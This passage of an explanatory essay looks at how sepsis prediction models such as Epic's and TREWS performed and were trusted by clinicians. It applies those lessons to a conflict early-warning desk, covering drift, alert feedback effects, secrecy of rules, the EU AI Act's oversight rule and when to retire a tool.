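Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in which 7 percent of patients developed sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At the usual threshold, recall was 33 percent and precision was 12 percent, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

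Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses. But raising the threshold can only lower recall, and the model was already missing two-thirds of cases. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic's definition, based on billing codes, was too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

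A score can also look accurate because it picks up what doctors already suspect. If a doctor orders antibiotics and the model counts antibiotics as an indicator, the score rises too late to help her. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's success rate fell from 87 to 63 percent when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. At one large hospital system, staff acknowledged only 13 percent of the model's alerts in 2023.

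In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital system can train on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four US hospital systems, while the old version kept running silently for comparison.

| At the threshold that catches 60% of cases | Version 1 | Version 2 |
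|---|---|---|
| AUROC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Precision, counted per hospital visit | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better in all four systems, and still did fairly well on data from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate. The score needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 in one system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many patients or overload its staff with alerts.

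Comparisons between TREWS and Epic depend heavily on how precision is measured. Henry, Adams and colleagues contrast the one in three TREWS alerts that clinicians confirmed with a precision of 2.4 percent for a widely used rival, evidently Epic's first version. The 2.4 percent figure counts only alerts within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis. When both tools are judged per patient and by later diagnosis, precision is about 25 percent for TREWS and 12 percent for Epic's first version. TREWS is still ahead, but by a factor of about two rather than fourteen, and the hospitals and definitions of sepsis differed.

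### How much explanation contributed

Doctors disagree about why TREWS caught on. The American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports that the researchers suggested it was because the tool showed users which factors had triggered an alert, but interviews with users suggest a different explanation.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 doctors and 7 nurses at a 285-bed hospital that had used TREWS for at least six months. The screen listed the patient's measurements and starred the most influential. The software chose these by replacing each value with the population average and checking how much the risk changed. None of the clinicians fully understood the model, and they did not think knowing its logic in a particular case would change their decision. Many had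 little time to look at features such as the stars. They had come to trust TREWS by watching it work, hearing colleagues or department heads recommend it, and learning how researchers had tested it.

The alert that TREWS replaced at this hospital followed a simple published rule, which required at least two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction. Any doctor could have understood it, but clinicians found it imprecise, and one called it "irritating" because it kept repeating after a doctor had ruled out sepsis. TREWS was harder to understand but much better received. Too much else changed at once for this comparison to measure the effect of explanation, but it shows that a transparent rule can fail for other reasons.

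The timing of alerts probably mattered too. After feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, which reduced the warning time but gave doctors something to verify at the bedside. A conflict desk could likewise hold an alert until it rests on at least one finding that an analyst can confirm, provided enough time remains to act.

In the larger TREWS study, experience and workplace had the strongest links with prompt responses. Clinicians who had recently handled an alert and those in emergency departments were each 22 percent more likely to judge a new alert within three hours. People who already liked the tool may have used it more.

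No study has compared clinicians using TREWS with and without its reasons, so nobody knows how much the explanations contributed to its success. The interviews suggest that accuracy, timing and colleagues' opinions mattered more than an explanation of the calculation. The list of measurements may still have helped, because a doctor can check a blood pressure reading without needing to know how the model weighted it. The interviews also covered only users of a successful tool at one hospital. An intelligence analyst who has to defend a score in writing, and has no patient to examine, probably needs more explanation than they did.

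### What conflict-warning units ask for

Conflict-warning staff also want more than an explanation of the score. Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Conflict Early Warning*, report on a workshop that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the EU's diplomatic service held in Brussels in March 2025. It had 124 registered participants, and a panel on using research in policy included the German foreign ministry.

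In a survey of policymakers for the workshop, most said they regularly used quantitative data, but few used AI tools. Respondents mentioned poor access to data and tools, lack of training, doubts about data quality and too little time. They wanted tools that fit into the reports and briefings they already write. One speaker recalled that early machine-learning forecasts of violence had attracted little attention from policymakers.

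According to the panel, a forecast also has to come with answers to follow-up questions, such as who is fighting, where, how many people are affected and what kind of violence to expect. Other speakers reported demand for scenarios and for estimates of what it would cost to do nothing. A rule tree shows why a district scored 60, but it answers few of these questions. The desk could attach a one-page brief to each alert that states the tree's main findings in sentences an analyst can paste into her own report.

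Many desk officers are not used to working with data, so participants recommended simple screens, chatbots and "data translators", people who turn a model's output into advice. A chatbot's answers, like any written rationale, should come from the values stored in the rule tree. A data translator can also tell developers what users misunderstand. However, if the translator leaves, the desk may stop using the tool.

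Participants wanted to document cases in which a warning led to successful action, but they also cautioned against judging tools by hand-picked cases. A complete log of hits and misses would address both concerns. The workshop report summarises what participants said they needed, but does not show which of these features would change their decisions.

### Keeping the rule tree current

Each alert should carry the version number of the rules and parameters that produced it. If the desk extends the recruitment window from 60 to 90 days, for example, the new rules might become version 2.1. The desk can then run both versions for a few months, with the old one in the background, as the four hospital systems did, so that analysts can tell whether a rise in alerts comes from changes in the districts or from the new rule.

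Drift means that a tool's performance changes because the data or the world has changed. If a news service hires reporters in a remote province, protests there will appear to rise. An armed group that starts recruiting online will disappear from an indicator based on local radio.

The desk can detect drift sooner by watching the indicators than by waiting for outcomes. If recall fell from 80 to 60 percent, the tool would still have about a 40 percent chance of catching 13 or more of the next year's 20 outbreaks, and the desk could mistake that result for bad luck. But if the arrests indicator is normally positive in 5 percent of districts and that share jumps to 15 percent in a month, someone should check the source before the analysts have to deal with the alerts.

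Reviewers can use recorded overrides to find rules that need attention, and they should tell analysts what came of their objections. Analysts who never hear back will probably stop giving useful reasons.

But an override is an opinion, so the software should not treat it as the correct answer. The TREWS clinicians wrongly dismissed more alerts for patients without the usual symptoms. A model trained on those dismissals as if they were diagnoses would become worse at finding these patients. At the conflict desk, the rules should not change until someone has checked the outcomes of the overridden cases or confirmed the fault in the data.

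### When alerts change what people observe

Once analysts act on alerts, the record no longer shows what would have happened if they had not acted. Suppose early mediation prevents violence in 4 of the 16 districts that the tool correctly flagged. The log will contain 12 true alerts out of 115, so precision appears to fall from 14 to 10 percent, and recall from 80 to 75 percent. If the owners then refit the weights to these data, the tool will give too little weight to the warning signs in those four districts.

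Alerts can also make a tool look better than it is. If the desk sends monitors to every flagged district, they may find small attacks in ten of those districts that would otherwise have gone unreported. Precision then appears to rise to 23 percent, while similar attacks in other districts remain uncounted.

Sepsis researchers face the second problem because their definitions of sepsis depend partly on what doctors order. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help classify the patient as a sepsis case. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the measured accuracy of Epic's second version. They were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version, and a stable total can hide changes in which patients doctors test.

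The desk should record what it did after each alert, listing preventive action separately from extra monitoring. It should count violence using sources that cover flagged and unflagged districts equally. Withholding warnings at random would give the cleanest comparison, but few people would accept that when lives are at stake. The desk could instead choose some unflagged districts at random and monitor them in the same way as flagged ones. This would show how much violence the tool misses without depriving any district of a warning.

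### Keeping rules from the people being watched

Analysts need to see the rules, but an armed group that sees them can avoid triggering them. In the district that scored 60, the arms arrived 38 days after recruitment began. If the group knew about the 60-day window, it could delay the delivery until day 61, and the score would be 40, with no alert. Fraudsters can similarly keep payments just below a limit they have discovered.

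There is little published guidance on this tension. The Brussels panel said only that forecasting must balance openness with political sensitivities and keep some things confidential. It also noted that people on the ground manipulate conflict data, so sources still need to be checked even if the rules are secret.

It makes sense to decide how much to disclose indicator by indicator, because some signs are harder to hide than others. An armed group can simply stop making threats on the radio, but it can't easily prepare an attack without moving weapons. The owners could publish the general types of indicator and the tool's record of hits and misses, and keep exact time windows, thresholds and sources confidential. Analysts who handle the alerts should have access to all the rules, because they are the people most likely to notice a mistake. Informants' names should be removed from the rules,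 and a log should record who opened what.

Secrecy also protects bad rules from criticism. People wrongly flagged as fraudsters or extremists cannot challenge an indicator they don't know about. An outside reviewer with full access should therefore test the rules regularly and investigate complaints. In medicine, secrecy is hardly needed to prevent evasion, because a patient's infection doesn't change in response to the alert rules. A hospital supplier that keeps its model confidential mainly protects its own business, and makes the model's scores harder for doctors to assess.

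### The EU's human-oversight rule

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and ignore, override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not require any particular kind of explanation, and a rule tree would help with only some of these tasks.

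The requirement is not yet in force because an amending law postponed it. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* dates that law to 24 July 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include several in policing and public services. Some other high-risk systems have until 2028.

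Many early-warning tools will fall outside the rule. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security or defence, and Annex III makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. A forecast about districts rather than individuals may not be on Annex III's list. According to the Act's introductory text, software that only carries out rules written by people is not AI in the Act's sense, so a hand-written rule tree could be exempt from the duty even though a learned model doing the same job would be covered.

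Organisations that the rule doesn't cover could still use it as a checklist, but they should also test whether analysts reject wrong scores. An override button is of little use if analysts accept those scores anyway, as people did in many of the experiments on explanations.

### When to withdraw the tool

It makes sense to explain a tool better when analysts dismiss alerts that prove correct and the screen could have shown them why to take the alerts seriously. Other problems are reasons to withdraw the tool.

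A clearer display won't help if the silent run and a year of service show that the tool almost never flags an outbreak before the analysts do. It also won't help if no threshold gives enough true alerts to justify the time analysts spend on them. Owners should check both on their own cases, because a tool's performance can vary widely between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the AUROC of the first version of Epic's model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in different outside tests, and the bottom of that range is no better than chance.

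Owners should also retire a tool if analysts make worse decisions with it than without it, and attempts to fix the display and training have not helped. They should do the same if it repeatedly treats one group of people unfairly and nobody can correct the cause, or if the supplier won't reveal enough for them to investigate errors. Sometimes the data become unavailable. Participants at the Brussels workshop described funding cuts and growing restrictions on conflict data, and a tree with half its indicators unknown may no longer support a useful score.

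Organisations can be slow to withdraw a tool even when a better replacement is available. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations were using its second sepsis model, while more than 100 still used the first.

Switching a tool off is also risky, because analysts who have relied on its alerts for years may no longer scan the quiet districts. Some TREWS clinicians had a similar fear, that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves. The owners should announce the date, bring back manual checks before then, and keep the old tool running for a few months without showing its alerts, to see what the analysts now miss.
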